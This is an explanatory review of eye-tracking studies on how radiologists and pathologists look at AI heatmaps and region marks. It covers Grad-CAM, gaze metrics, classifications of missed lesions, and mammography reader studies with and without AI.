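# How clinicians look at heatmaps and visual explanations from medical AI

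## What the AI shows, what an eye tracker records, and the two accounts to be tested

Many AI systems that read medical images give a diagnosis or score and also mark the image to show what supports it, for example with a coloured layer over a chest X-ray or a circle on a mammogram. Researchers call these displays visual explanations. Developers add them so that the radiologist, dermatologist or pathologist who makes the final decision can check the AI's output against the image. Researchers can use eye tracking, which records where on a screen a person looks and for how long, to find out whether clinicians do check.

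There are two accounts of how a visual explanation affects the person reading the image. In the guidance account, it leads the clinician to the relevant tissue, which the clinician then inspects. In the substitution account, it replaces inspection, so the clinician looks at what the AI has picked out, accepts it, and gives the rest of the image too little attention. The difference matters most when the AI is wrong, because a clinician who relied on the explanation instead of inspecting the image has no independent opinion with which to catch the error.

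People are poor at reporting where they have looked, which is a reason to use an eye tracker even though asking clinicians would be cheaper. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. Their answers were no better than their guesses about where somebody else might have looked.

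### Marks, named features and heatmaps

The simplest display is the region mark, an outline or symbol placed where the software detects a possible finding. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial breast screening system that scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100, with 100 the highest likelihood of cancer. Images released with *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), show that readers saw diamonds for calcifications (small calcium deposits) and circles for soft-tissue lesions, each with a number beside it, so they saw both the location and how suspicious the system rated it. An examination falls in the low-risk category if its highest score is under 40 and in the very-high-risk category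 if it is 80 or more.

Some studies use marks that no AI produced. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed radiologists chest radiographs with boxes around lung nodules and told them that the boxes came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity (meaning it flags 80% of diseased cases and does not flag 80% of healthy ones). In fact, the researchers took the correct boxes from expert annotations, and a radiologist placed the wrong ones on things that people often mistake for nodules, such as overlapping ribs and nipple shadows. This let the researchers control exactly when the "AI" erred, but Matsumoto and colleagues acknowledge that a real product may err differently.

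*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* presents a system that names dermoscopic features, the patterns dermatologists look for in a magnified view of a mole, and shows where each one lies. A dermatologist can check whether a named feature is there, so it is easier to refute than a patch of colour, which marks a location without giving a reason.

The patch of colour is the saliency heatmap, an overlay showing which parts of an image most affected a model's output. Moradizeyveh, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-Guided Multimodal Fusion*, group the methods for making heatmaps by how they calculate them. Perturbation methods alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. Backpropagation methods trace the output's sensitivity back to individual pixels, which gives fine detail. Activation methods combine the maps inside a late layer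 of the network and give broader, blurrier patches. Most heatmaps are post hoc, meaning that they explain a finished model. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, gives Grad-CAM as an example of a post hoc method and contrasts such methods with models designed to be interpretable.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter in the last layer of filters produces a feature map, which is a small grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs in the image and low elsewhere. Grad-CAM identifies which maps matter for a given answer and adds those maps together.

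Take a network that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia. The image goes through the network, which gives a raw score *y* for the class *c*, "pneumonia". The method then computes a gradient for every cell of every feature map, that is, how much the pneumonia score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all *Z* cells of feature map *k* gives the map a single weight:

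$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here *A* with the index *k* is the feature map, and *i* and *j* pick out a cell in it. A large positive weight means that more of this pattern would push the pneumonia score up. The heatmap is the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with the negative values removed:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

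ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose there were only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where the maps hold 2 and 3 gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 and lights up. A cell where they hold 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which ReLU turns into zero, so it stays dark. Software then stretches the small grid to the size of the image and colours it.

Each of these steps limits what a clinician can infer from the result. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended class and located objects less well. But the ReLU also makes a pneumonia heatmap leave out every region that lowered the pneumonia score. The grid is also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks they mainly used. On a chest radiograph 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm wide, about the width of a large lung nodule. The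 smooth edges of the coloured patch come from stretching this grid over the image, so they carry no anatomical detail.

A bright area on a heatmap shows what moved the model's score, which may not be disease. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on photographs from an image search to tell doctors from nurses. It did well on more pictures from the same search, but its accuracy dropped to 82% on a separate test set. The heatmaps lit up faces and hairstyles. The network had learned to sort by gender, because 78% of the doctor pictures showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. With a balanced training set, accuracy rose to 90%. The heatmaps had correctly shown which features the network used, even when those features were a poor basis for telling doctors from nurses. A chest X-ray network might similarly raise its pneumonia score because of a tube or a printed label, and Grad-CAM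 would then light up the tube or label.

Grad-CAM can also produce a clear heatmap for something the network rates as very unlikely. In another test, the researchers altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network was more than 99.99% confident it showed an airliner. When they asked for the "dog" and "cat" heatmaps, Grad-CAM still located both animals, though the network now gave them almost no probability. This is evidence that the method is robust, but it also means that a clinician who sees a crisp patch over a lung can't tell, without the score, whether the model rated an abnormality as likely.

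The map also doesn't describe the model exactly. To check how closely it does, Selvaraju and colleagues covered 2,510 everyday photographs one patch at a time and recorded how the network's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the brightness of the Grad-CAM map was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations for other methods ranged from 0.168 to 0.220, so Grad-CAM agreed best, but only loosely. The test didn't measure whether the bright areas fall where clinicians look of their own accord.

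### What the tracker measures

The tracker in the breast-screening study sat in front of the screen and consisted of a camera between two infrared lights. The lights reflect off the eyes, and the system uses the reflections to compute where on the screen the reader is looking. When people look at a picture, their eyes rest on one spot for a few tenths of a second, which is called a fixation, and then jump to another in a fast movement called a saccade. Wu and Wolfe put the rate at about four voluntary eye movements a second. The sequence of fixations and saccades is called the scanpath.

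Researchers usually quantify a scanpath by defining areas of interest, which are parts of the screen within which they measure gaze. Matsumoto and colleagues used the box around the nodule plus a margin of 50 pixels, or about 1.1 degrees of visual angle, roughly the reach of the sharpest part of human vision. Dwell time is the total time the gaze spends in an area of interest, and time to first fixation is how long the eye takes to reach it. A gaze transition is a move from one area of interest to another, such as from the AI's advice to the original image.

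The radiology evidence links long dwells to errors about as often as to careful, correct readings. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* cites work in which radiologists looked longer at places where they missed an abnormality than at places where they found one. In the studies that *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* reviews, false alarms drew the longest dwell times. Radiologists seem to look longer at places that are hard to read, where they also make more errors.

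Fixation coverage is the share of an image that lies within a set distance of at least one fixation. Gommers and colleagues set the distance at 2.5 degrees, which is about 2.6 cm on a screen 60 cm away. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reproduces an example from the study in which one radiologist, reading a healthy woman's mammogram without AI, covered 12.3% of the breast. Matsumoto and colleagues instead laid a grid over the lungs and counted the squares that the gaze path crossed, including the jumps between fixations. Their three readers had median coverages between 47% and 86%. The two studies used different images and measured coverage differently, so the higher percentages don't mean that chest readers are several times as thorough as breast readers.

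Any measure of how much of an image a reader has covered depends on a guess about how much a person takes in around the point of fixation. Wu and Wolfe call this area the useful field of view, and estimates of its size vary. One study of lung nodules found a radius of 3.5 degrees most effective. Another found that detection fell by half when the nodule lay 5 degrees from the fixation. The field is wider for larger targets and narrower against cluttered backgrounds. Wu and Wolfe therefore advise caution with absolute coverage, but accept comparisons of coverage between two conditions, provided that the useful field stays the same in both. It may not stay the same when AI marks are shown, since a reader who expects the software to point things out may attend more narrowly around each fixation, and coverage figures would not reflect this.

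### Three ways to miss a lesion

The most influential use of gaze in radiology is a classification of missed findings by Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues, who recorded clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. In a search error, the reader never fixates the nodule. In a recognition error, the reader fixates it briefly and moves on. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for a long time or returns to it, but does not report it. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019), a fixation had to fall within 2.8 degrees of the nodule to count, and a threshold of 600 milliseconds separated recognition errors from decision errors. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

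In most misses, then, the reader had already looked at the nodule. Wu and Wolfe recount an extreme case from a lung CT study in which researchers pasted a picture of a gorilla into the scan. 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice it, although their eyes rested on it for an average of 329 milliseconds.

The cut-offs are conventions, and changing them changes how errors are classified. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of errors in images with several abnormalities, argues that a single dwell-time limit may misclassify errors because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. In *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection*, Mondal, Carter and colleagues (2026) pooled gaze data from 56 readers of abdominal CT scans. They counted a missed tumour as a search error if the reader had looked at it for less than two seconds,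 and otherwise as a decision error. Of 75 tumours, 37 were mainly subject to search errors and 38 to decision errors. With a limit of one second, seven tumours moved from the search group to the decision group, for a split of 30 to 45. A "search error" in this study may also include a tumour that the reader fixated for a second and a half, which Kundel and Nodine would have classified as a decision error, so error rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies used comparable limits.

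*RadAI* (2026), a paper on gaze-based teaching videos for chest X-rays, notes that attention guidance addresses search errors, which account for roughly a third of misses. Consistent with this, Mondal and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31 readers made fewer search errors after training (8.1%, down from 10.8%), but their classification errors and overall accuracy did not improve. An AI mark that only directed the eyes could prevent only the misses in which the reader never looked at the abnormality, and perhaps some in which the reader looked away too soon. But a box around a nodule also tells the reader that the area is suspicious, which can overturn a decision to dismiss it. When AI support reduces decision errors, the reader has probably taken into account the AI's assessment as well as its guidance on where to look. This may be entirely sensible, but it also makes the reader vulnerable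 when the assessment is wrong.

### Why the layout matters

What we can learn from a fixation depends on where the designers put the explanation. In Matsumoto and colleagues' study, the boxes lay on the radiograph. A reader looking inside a box sees both the mark and the tissue, and eye tracking can't distinguish which one has the reader's attention. During the extra dwell time, the reader might be studying the nodule's edge or wondering whether to believe the box. A heatmap over the image adds another problem because it tints the tissue the reader has to judge.

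If the heatmap is shown beside an unmarked copy of the image, researchers can treat the two as separate areas of interest. They can then count how often a reader looks from the bright patch to the same spot in the original, and measure how long the reader stays there. The areas must be further apart than the tracker's error. Mondal and colleagues report an error equivalent to about 15 mm of anatomy, which is small enough to distinguish the two panels but too large to distinguish a small nodule from the vessel next to it.

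Placing images side by side changes how clinicians read them as well as what an eye tracker measures. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which radiologists compared new mammograms with old ones, either side by side or by switching between them in the same place. The radiologists made many extra saccades when the images were side by side, and switching took about 15% less time. So gaze data from a study with separate panels are easier to interpret, but the task may differ from the one in a clinic where the AI's marks lie on top of the image.

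Timing can also help separate gaze on the marks from gaze on the tissue. In the breast-screening study, radiologists could look at the mammogram before activating the marks, so Gommers and colleagues could compare coverage before and after activation. Any gaze on the image before the marks appeared must have been on tissue. Matsumoto and colleagues displayed their boxes while the radiologists read, which is called concurrent reading, so their study had no unassisted period to compare.

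### Appropriate reliance

Nina Kottler, a radiology AI executive, told Smithsonian Magazine that the goal is to accept the AI when it is right and dismiss it every time it is wrong, which she called "not necessarily easy". Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance.

| | Clinician accepts the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: the clinician loses a correct answer |
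| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: the clinician adopts the error | Appropriate reliance: the clinician catches the error |

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* lists automation bias and algorithmic aversion among the central risks of the technology. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking, and algorithmic aversion is an unwarranted reluctance to follow one. An AI can also give wrong advice by leaving disease unmarked, which is a false-negative suggestion. A clinician who takes the unmarked image as reassurance has accepted that advice, even though there was no mark to look at.

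The two rows of the table need separate figures because a single overall rate obscures the difference between them. Matsumoto and colleagues arranged their 180 radiographs so that the boxes, or their absence, were right in 144. A reader who copied the boxes blindly would have scored 80% while getting all the other 36 wrong.

A reader can agree with the AI without relying on it. One of the three radiologists agreed with 99% of the correct boxes, but also got 82% of those cases right in a session without boxes, so most of the agreement did not require the AI. To isolate the AI's influence, a study needs the same reader's answers with and without the advice, so that it can compute how much the advice changed them.

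Some early evidence suggests that visual explanations help people judge an AI. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers explanations from two networks, one more accurate than the other, and the workers tended to rate the more accurate network as more reliable. But the study used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers were comparing the models overall and never had to catch a mistake.

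### What guidance and substitution predict

When the AI correctly marks a lesion, both accounts predict that the reader will get to it sooner and look at it for longer. Under guidance, this happens because the mark prompts a proper inspection, and under substitution, because the mark attracts the eye. More gaze on a correctly marked lesion therefore cannot distinguish between the accounts, yet it is the result that studies most often report. Matsumoto and colleagues included cases with missing and wrong boxes, but restricted their main gaze analysis to the 96 radiographs with a correct box.

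Gaze on unmarked tissue is more informative. Guidance predicts that readers search the rest of the image much as they would without AI, while substitution predicts that they search less of it. A fall in coverage does not prove substitution, because skilled readers look at less of an image anyway. Wu and Wolfe cite a CT study in which radiologists searched an average of 26% of the lung tissue, which contained 75% of the nodules. Skipping tissue that never contains lesions is efficient, so a fall in coverage would count against the AI only if it left lesions unseen.

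That makes the AI's own misses the best test. If marks only guide the search, readers should look at and report an unmarked lesion about as often as they would without AI. If marks substitute for the search, readers should fixate the lesion less often and for less time, and report it less often. Readers could also look at the lesion for as long as ever and then dismiss it because the software did not mark it, which gaze alone would not reveal. Kundel and Nodine's categories help to separate these two forms of substitution, since the first would produce more search errors and the second more decision errors. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, set out to test the effect of incorrect suggestions directly by tracking the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme in England as they read mammograms.

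A wrong mark on healthy tissue is harder to interpret. The guidance account predicts that the reader will inspect the mark and reject it, while the substitution account predicts that the reader will accept it after little inspection. A reader who looks for a long time and then accepts the mark fits neither account well, because they inspected it and still missed the error.

The same radiologist may also do both in one working day. Jessie Gommers, joint first author of the breast-screening study, told RSNA that high scores prompted a second, more careful look, whereas low scores probably reassured readers and let them move on faster. The second look is an example of guidance. Moving on faster saves time if the low score is right, but can lead the reader to miss a cancer if it is wrong.

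## Clinicians' gaze compared with heatmaps they were not shown

Some researchers record where clinicians look when reading images without AI, then compare this with the heatmap from a neural network run on the same images. These studies test whether the heatmap would point to places that clinicians already inspect. They can't directly test the guidance and substitution accounts, because the clinicians never see the heatmap.

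### Chest radiographs

In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used 91 chest X-rays that the same five radiologists had read while dictating reports. They turned each reading into a gaze map by placing a soft round spot on every fixation, brighter for longer fixations, and adding the spots together.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues then trained networks to recognise 14 labels, such as an abnormality or "no finding". The networks were only moderately accurate. Given one image with a label and one without, they ranked the one with the label higher about 77% of the time. Grad-CAM makes a separate heatmap for each label, but a radiologist looks for everything in one reading, so the researchers had to merge the heatmaps. A plain average of all 14 matched the radiologists' gaze better than a merger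 of only the heatmaps for labels that the network predicted were present. The researchers suggest that this is because radiologists also have to look for abnormalities that turn out to be absent. But a clinician using an AI product would probably see a heatmap for a disease that the AI predicts, which is closer to the version that matched gaze less well.

Some of the networks also had attention gates, which are layers that learn to mask out parts of the image. Each mask is a kind of heatmap, called an attention map, and the researchers compared these maps with gaze too.

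The first measure of similarity was the correlation between two maps, pixel by pixel:

$$\mathrm{NCC}(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{P-1}\sum_{p} \frac{x_1(p)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} \times \frac{x_2(p)-\mu_2}{\sigma_2}$$

*P* is the number of pixels, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each map. A pixel raises the score if both maps are brighter than their own average there, or both darker, and lowers it if one is brighter and the other darker. The result is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones.

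A correlation of 0.4 is hard to interpret without a comparison. As an upper limit, the researchers compared each radiologist's gaze with the average gaze of the other four, which gave 0.632. As a lower limit, they used a filled outline of the lungs and the space between them. The outline contains no information about disease, yet it scored 0.637, so it predicted where a radiologist looked as well as the other radiologists' average gaze did.

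This happened because chest X-rays all have much the same layout and radiologists spend most of their time on the same central parts. Any map that is bright over the lungs will get a good score, whatever the patient has. To correct for this, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues averaged the gaze maps from all the images, after aligning the lungs, and subtracted each heatmap's correlation with that average:

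$$\mathrm{sNCC}(G, H) = \mathrm{NCC}(G, H) - \mathrm{NCC}(B, H)$$

*G* is the gaze on this X-ray, *H* is the heatmap and *B* is radiologists' average gaze pattern on chest X-rays. The corrected score is positive only if the heatmap resembles the gaze on this X-ray more than it resembles the average pattern. The lung outline's score falls to −0.187, so its correlation with the average pattern was about 0.82.

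| Map compared with the radiologists' gaze | Correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.028 |
| Outline of the lungs | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, all labels, network without attention gates | 0.437 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, all labels, network with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 |
| Grad-CAM, only labels judged present, network with attention gates | 0.194 | −0.002 |
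| Better of the two attention maps | 0.359 | −0.007 |

Before the correction, the network without attention gates scored higher because its heatmaps overlapped the areas that radiologists always look at. After the correction, the network with attention gates scored higher, and its score was almost identical to another radiologist's. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as other radiologists' gaze does.

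That is accurate, but the standard is easy to meet. The corrected score can range from −2 to 2, with 0 for a random map, and the radiologists scored 0.028 when compared with each other. The correction removes the effect of their shared habit of looking at the lungs, which leaves very little agreement for a heatmap to match.

The second measure also gives a less favourable result. It is how often the heatmap is brighter at a location radiologists looked at than at one taken from the average gaze pattern. Chance would score 0.5, the best heatmap scored 0.529, and other radiologists' gaze scored 0.558, so on this measure the radiologists resembled each other more than the heatmap resembled them.

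The similarity also came almost entirely from abnormal images. On the 74 X-rays that most of the radiologists considered abnormal, the heatmap scored 0.538 on the second measure. On the 17 normal ones it scored 0.497, which is no better than chance. Radiologists still have to search a normal X-ray, which produces a gaze map with no obvious centre, while the heatmap has no disease to highlight.

### Comparing heatmaps with disease instead of gaze

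A heatmap can also be compared with the disease it is supposed to find. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes one such benchmark, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren, Adriel Saporta and their colleagues. They measured how reliably and accurately seven widely used saliency methods could identify the pathology in ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose on X-rays, such as lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. They concluded that heatmaps may not yet be ready for clinical use.

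A heatmap can match the location of disease well but match clinicians' gaze poorly. A heatmap that highlighted only a small lung lesion would be ideal for locating the lesion, but a radiologist would also have looked at the heart, the ribs and the other lung to rule out other problems. Neither comparison tests whether the heatmap correctly shows what the network relied on. If the network relied on a label printed on the image, an accurate heatmap would highlight the label and match both disease and gaze poorly.

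Some newer work uses gaze to train models, which makes agreement between gaze and heatmaps harder to interpret. Wu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *GazeXPErT*, recorded the gaze of 13 specialists and trainees looking for tumours in 346 whole-body PET/CT scans, which combine a map of metabolic activity with a CT image. Adding the gaze data raised a tumour-outlining model's overlap score from 0.60 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. But the readers marked each tumour by looking at it and pressing a key, so their gaze partly recorded their answers. A model trained this way can be expected to highlight what experts look at, so the resemblance is not independent evidence that it reasons well.

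### Pathologists and a network on skin cancer

The best-known comparison in pathology is *Artificial neural networks and pathologists recognize basal cell carcinomas* (Kimeswenger, Tschandl and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained a network on 820 microscope slides to detect basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer. The network detected 96.5% of the cancers and correctly identified 91.0% of the slides without cancer. The regions it relied on differed significantly from those that pathologists looked at (p < 0.0001).

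The heatmap in this study came from the network's own weighting of the slide, which works differently from Grad-CAM. *Detecting cutaneous basal cell carcinomas* (Kimeswenger, Rumetshofer and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the same group, explains the method. A typical slide in their collection was about 57,000 by 26,000 pixels, far too large for an ordinary image network, so they cut each slide into squares of 224 by 224 pixels, about 30,000 for a typical slide, and discarded the empty ones. The training data said only whether each slide contained cancer, so the network had to learn which squares mattered.

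It does this by giving every square a weight. A first network turns square *k* into a list of numbers, *h*, and a small second network turns that list into a weight:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp\{w^{\top}\tanh(V h_k^{\top})\}}{\sum_{j}\exp\{w^{\top}\tanh(V h_j^{\top})\}}$$

The network learns *w* and *V* during training, and the part inside the curly brackets is a raw score for the square. Taking the exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to one. The network then bases its diagnosis on the weighted average of all the squares. If a slide had only three squares, with raw scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the first would be the brightest on the heatmap.

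Raw scores of −3, −5 and −5 would give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. The heatmap therefore shows which squares mattered more than others on the same slide, and even a healthy slide can have a bright spot. The weight doesn't show whether a square made the network more or less likely to diagnose cancer. This kind of map can show evidence against a diagnosis in the same colour as evidence for it, whereas Grad-CAM's ReLU step leaves out the evidence against.

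The comparison used only four readers and nine skin slides, according to Lopes, Ward and Cecchini (2024) in *Eye tracking in digital pathology*. Thai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PathoGaze1.0*, describe the readers as a qualified consultant and trainees. In one study that Lopes and colleagues review, experienced pathologists made an average of 55 fixations and less experienced ones 179, so the network's heatmap might have matched the readers' gaze better or worse if all four had been consultants.

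Kimeswenger and colleagues suggest that networks could reveal diagnostic patterns that pathologists don't yet use. This is possible, since the network was accurate, but it could also have learned something of no medical interest. The slides in the 2019 paper came from two hospitals, and the researchers did not standardise the stain colours. If one hospital had supplied a larger share of the cancers, its shade of stain would have helped to predict the diagnosis. The p-value is compatible with either explanation, and it doesn't measure the size of the difference between the network and the pathologists.

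### Recording attention on a slide larger than the screen

A radiologist can usually see a whole chest X-ray at once, but a pathologist sees a slide through a rectangle called the viewport, which shows one part at a time and has to be moved and zoomed. An eye tracker records only where on the screen the pathologist is looking, and that spot can show different tissue a second later. To convert gaze into a position on the slide, the software must also record the viewport's position and zoom level.

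Suppose the left edge of the viewport is at pixel 20,000 of the slide and the pathologist looks 500 screen pixels to the right of it. At full zoom, where one screen pixel shows one slide pixel, the gaze is at slide pixel 20,500. If the pathologist has zoomed out so that each screen pixel covers 16 slide pixels, the gaze is at 28,000. Zooming out also multiplies the tracker's error. On a slide with pixels 0.24 micrometres wide, an error of 30 screen pixels would be about 7 micrometres of tissue at full zoom, roughly the size of a cell, but about 115 micrometres when zoomed out. A comparison with a heatmap can therefore be precise for some fixations and very rough for others in the same reading.

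Thai and colleagues built software that records gaze, viewport, mouse movements and diagnoses together, and published the data as PathoGaze1.0. It covers 11 pathologists and 397 slides of lymph nodes, some containing breast cancer that has spread. The pathologists worked without a chin rest, on the type of monitor they routinely use. Eight took part in two experiments a year apart, and the researchers give an example of one participant who looked at the same slides differently the second time. If one person's gaze changes this much between readings, a heatmap's similarity to a single gaze recording will depend partly on which reading the researchers used.

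Pathologists can also miss disease through navigation errors, which Kundel and Nodine's categories don't include. In a navigation error, the pathologist never brings the tumour into the viewport, or never enlarges it enough to see it. In *Analyzing the Sources of Error in Visual Search of Whole Slide Images*, Thai, Ling and colleagues (2025) counted misses among ten pathologists who each read 60 lymph node slides, 45 of them with cancer. On average, the pathologists missed 46.1% of the cancers, with individual rates from 17.8% to 73.3%. They had never fixated the tumour in 67.5% of the misses. In 11.7% they had looked at it or near it only briefly, and in 20.4% they had examined it and judged it benign.

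In the classic chest X-ray studies, search errors made up only about 30% of misses. The higher share in pathology probably reflects the size of the slides and the choice of cases. PathoGaze1.0 describes a set of the same size and composition in which 28 of the 45 cancers were no more than 2 mm across, so the miss rate shouldn't be taken as typical of hospital work. But the higher share of search errors suggests that using an AI mark to direct the eye could help pathologists more than radiologists.

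Treating gaze as the standard for a heatmap is a problem when the pathologist never looked at the tumour, because a heatmap that matched the pathologist's gaze perfectly would leave out the tumour too.

#### Using the viewport without an eye tracker

Some researchers record only the viewport, which needs no special equipment and lets pathologists take part from anywhere. For *Measuring and Predicting Where and When Pathologists Focus their Visual Attention*, Chakraborty, Xue and colleagues (2025) collected 1,016 readings of 123 prostate cancer slides from 43 pathologists at 11 institutions. Their software recorded the position and magnification of the viewport 20 times a second.

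An earlier study, *Visual attention analysis of pathologists examining whole slide images of Prostate cancer* (2022), made attention maps from such data by counting how many recorded viewports contained each pixel, then blurring the counts slightly and rescaling them. With 13 pathologists and five slides, the maps had an average correlation of 0.714 with the tumour areas a specialist had outlined, ranging from 0.473 to 0.877 for individual slides.

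These viewport maps are cruder than gaze maps. They count every pixel in the viewport equally, wherever the pathologist is looking, and a zoomed-out view adds points to most of the slide at once. Lopes and colleagues left viewport-only studies out of their review because the method can't follow the eyes within the viewport. The prostate study also reports no correction for areas that pathologists tend to view on any slide. This kind of correction changed the result for chest X-rays, but it might matter less for prostate slides because their layout varies more.

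A flat map also omits magnification. In the lymph node study, residents zoomed about twice as often as their more experienced colleagues (34.9 times versus 17.2) and viewed the tissue at a higher average magnification. A glance at low power and a close inspection of individual cells could leave equally bright spots on a map, even though only the close inspection would let a pathologist check a claim about the cells.

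Researchers have trained models on both gaze and viewport data. Chakraborty and colleagues' model predicts where a pathologist will look next, and they hope to use it for teaching. Its map forecasts human behaviour, so it doesn't explain a diagnosis. *Deep learning quantifies pathologists’ visual patterns for whole slide image diagnosis* (2025) describes PEAN, a system trained on recorded gaze to diagnose skin lesions. PEAN was right in 96.3% of cases across five categories. In *Decoding Expertise from Pathologists' Diagnostic Processes on Whole Slide Images*, a manuscript on the same system, the developers report that PEAN's heatmap overlaps with the pathologists' gaze and with tumour areas the pathologists outlined by hand. The overlap with the outlines is more informative, because PEAN learned from gaze.

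### Why agreement and disagreement are hard to interpret

A heatmap can match where a clinician looks even when the model and the clinician use that area differently. Suppose a network has learned that patients with a chest drain usually have a collapsed lung, and raises its score whenever it detects a drain. A radiologist also looks at the drain, but to check that the tip is in the right place. The heatmap and the radiologist's gaze would both fall on the drain, yet the network would miss a collapsed lung in a patient who hasn't been treated yet and so has no drain.

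Gaze doesn't show what the clinician concluded. For this reason, Wu and colleagues recorded a tumour as recognised only when the reader deliberately selected it and confirmed the choice. If a radiologist looks at a nodule and dismisses it while the network correctly flags it, the gaze map and the heatmap may be almost identical even though the diagnoses are opposite.

Disagreement between a clinician's gaze and a heatmap is just as ambiguous. The heatmap may show a tumour that the clinician overlooked or an artefact that the clinician was right to ignore. Sometimes neither is wrong, as when one pathologist in PathoGaze1.0 diagnosed a slide without fixating on all of the tumour, because part of a tumour can be enough to make the diagnosis. A heatmap that highlighted the whole tumour would have differed from that pathologist's gaze but supported the same diagnosis. To judge whether the gaze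 or the heatmap is right, researchers need an independent record of where the disease is, such as an expert's outline or a later biopsy.

High similarity between heatmaps and gaze isn't clearly desirable. A heatmap that always matched the clinician's gaze would never direct them to something they would have missed. It could still affect the decision by making them more confident about a spot they had already inspected, which would help or harm depending on whether the AI was right. A heatmap that differs from gaze can direct a clinician to an overlooked tumour or waste their time on healthy tissue. The similarity score doesn't measure whether the clinician would check the heatmap against the tissue or simply accept it.

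To find out which they do, researchers have to track clinicians' eyes while showing them the heatmap. For pathology, Lopes and colleagues review 22 studies and PathoGaze1.0 lists studies up to 2026, but no study in either is described as showing pathologists an AI overlay. Evidence on automation bias among pathologists therefore comes mainly from their diagnoses.

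## Reading the same kind of image with and without AI marks

Researchers can measure how AI marks affect clinicians' search by tracking the same clinicians' eyes as they read images with and without the marks. They can compare how much of each image the clinicians viewed, how long they looked at the lesion and how often they were right. Most studies of this kind average over all their cases, or include only cases in which the AI was right, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong.

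### Twelve radiologists and 150 mammograms

Gommers and colleagues tested twelve Dutch radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience in breast screening. Each read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, first unaided and then with AI at least 52 days later. In the AI session, the software showed its overall risk category when a radiologist opened a case, but showed the marks and their scores only after the radiologist clicked a button. The radiologists rated their suspicion on a slider and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

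The main measure of accuracy was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a radiologist gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen woman without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average AUC rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it, and no radiologist's AUC fell.

The change in recall decisions was less clear. With AI, the radiologists recalled 87.2% of the women with cancer, up from 81.7%, and correctly cleared 91.1% of the women without cancer, up from 89.0%. Both differences could be due to chance (P = 0.06 and P = 0.46).

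These averages combine radiologists who responded to the AI in different ways. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, gives figures for each reader. With AI, four of the twelve recalled fewer women with cancer, but also fewer women without cancer. The most experienced radiologist recalled more of both groups, going from 76% to 91% of the women with cancer and from 1% to 17% of the women without it. This reader's AUC stayed at 0.95, so the AI seems to have made them more willing to recall women but no better at telling who had cancer.

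The eye tracker recorded two clear changes:

| Average per examination | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time fixating on the lesion region | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion region | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |

Overall reading time changed only slightly, but radiologists spent less time on examinations that the AI rated low risk (20.1 seconds, down from 25.1) and more on those it rated medium-high (47.2 seconds, up from 36.7). They also tended to take longer when they changed their decision to a recall, whether the change newly detected a cancer or mistakenly recalled a woman without one.

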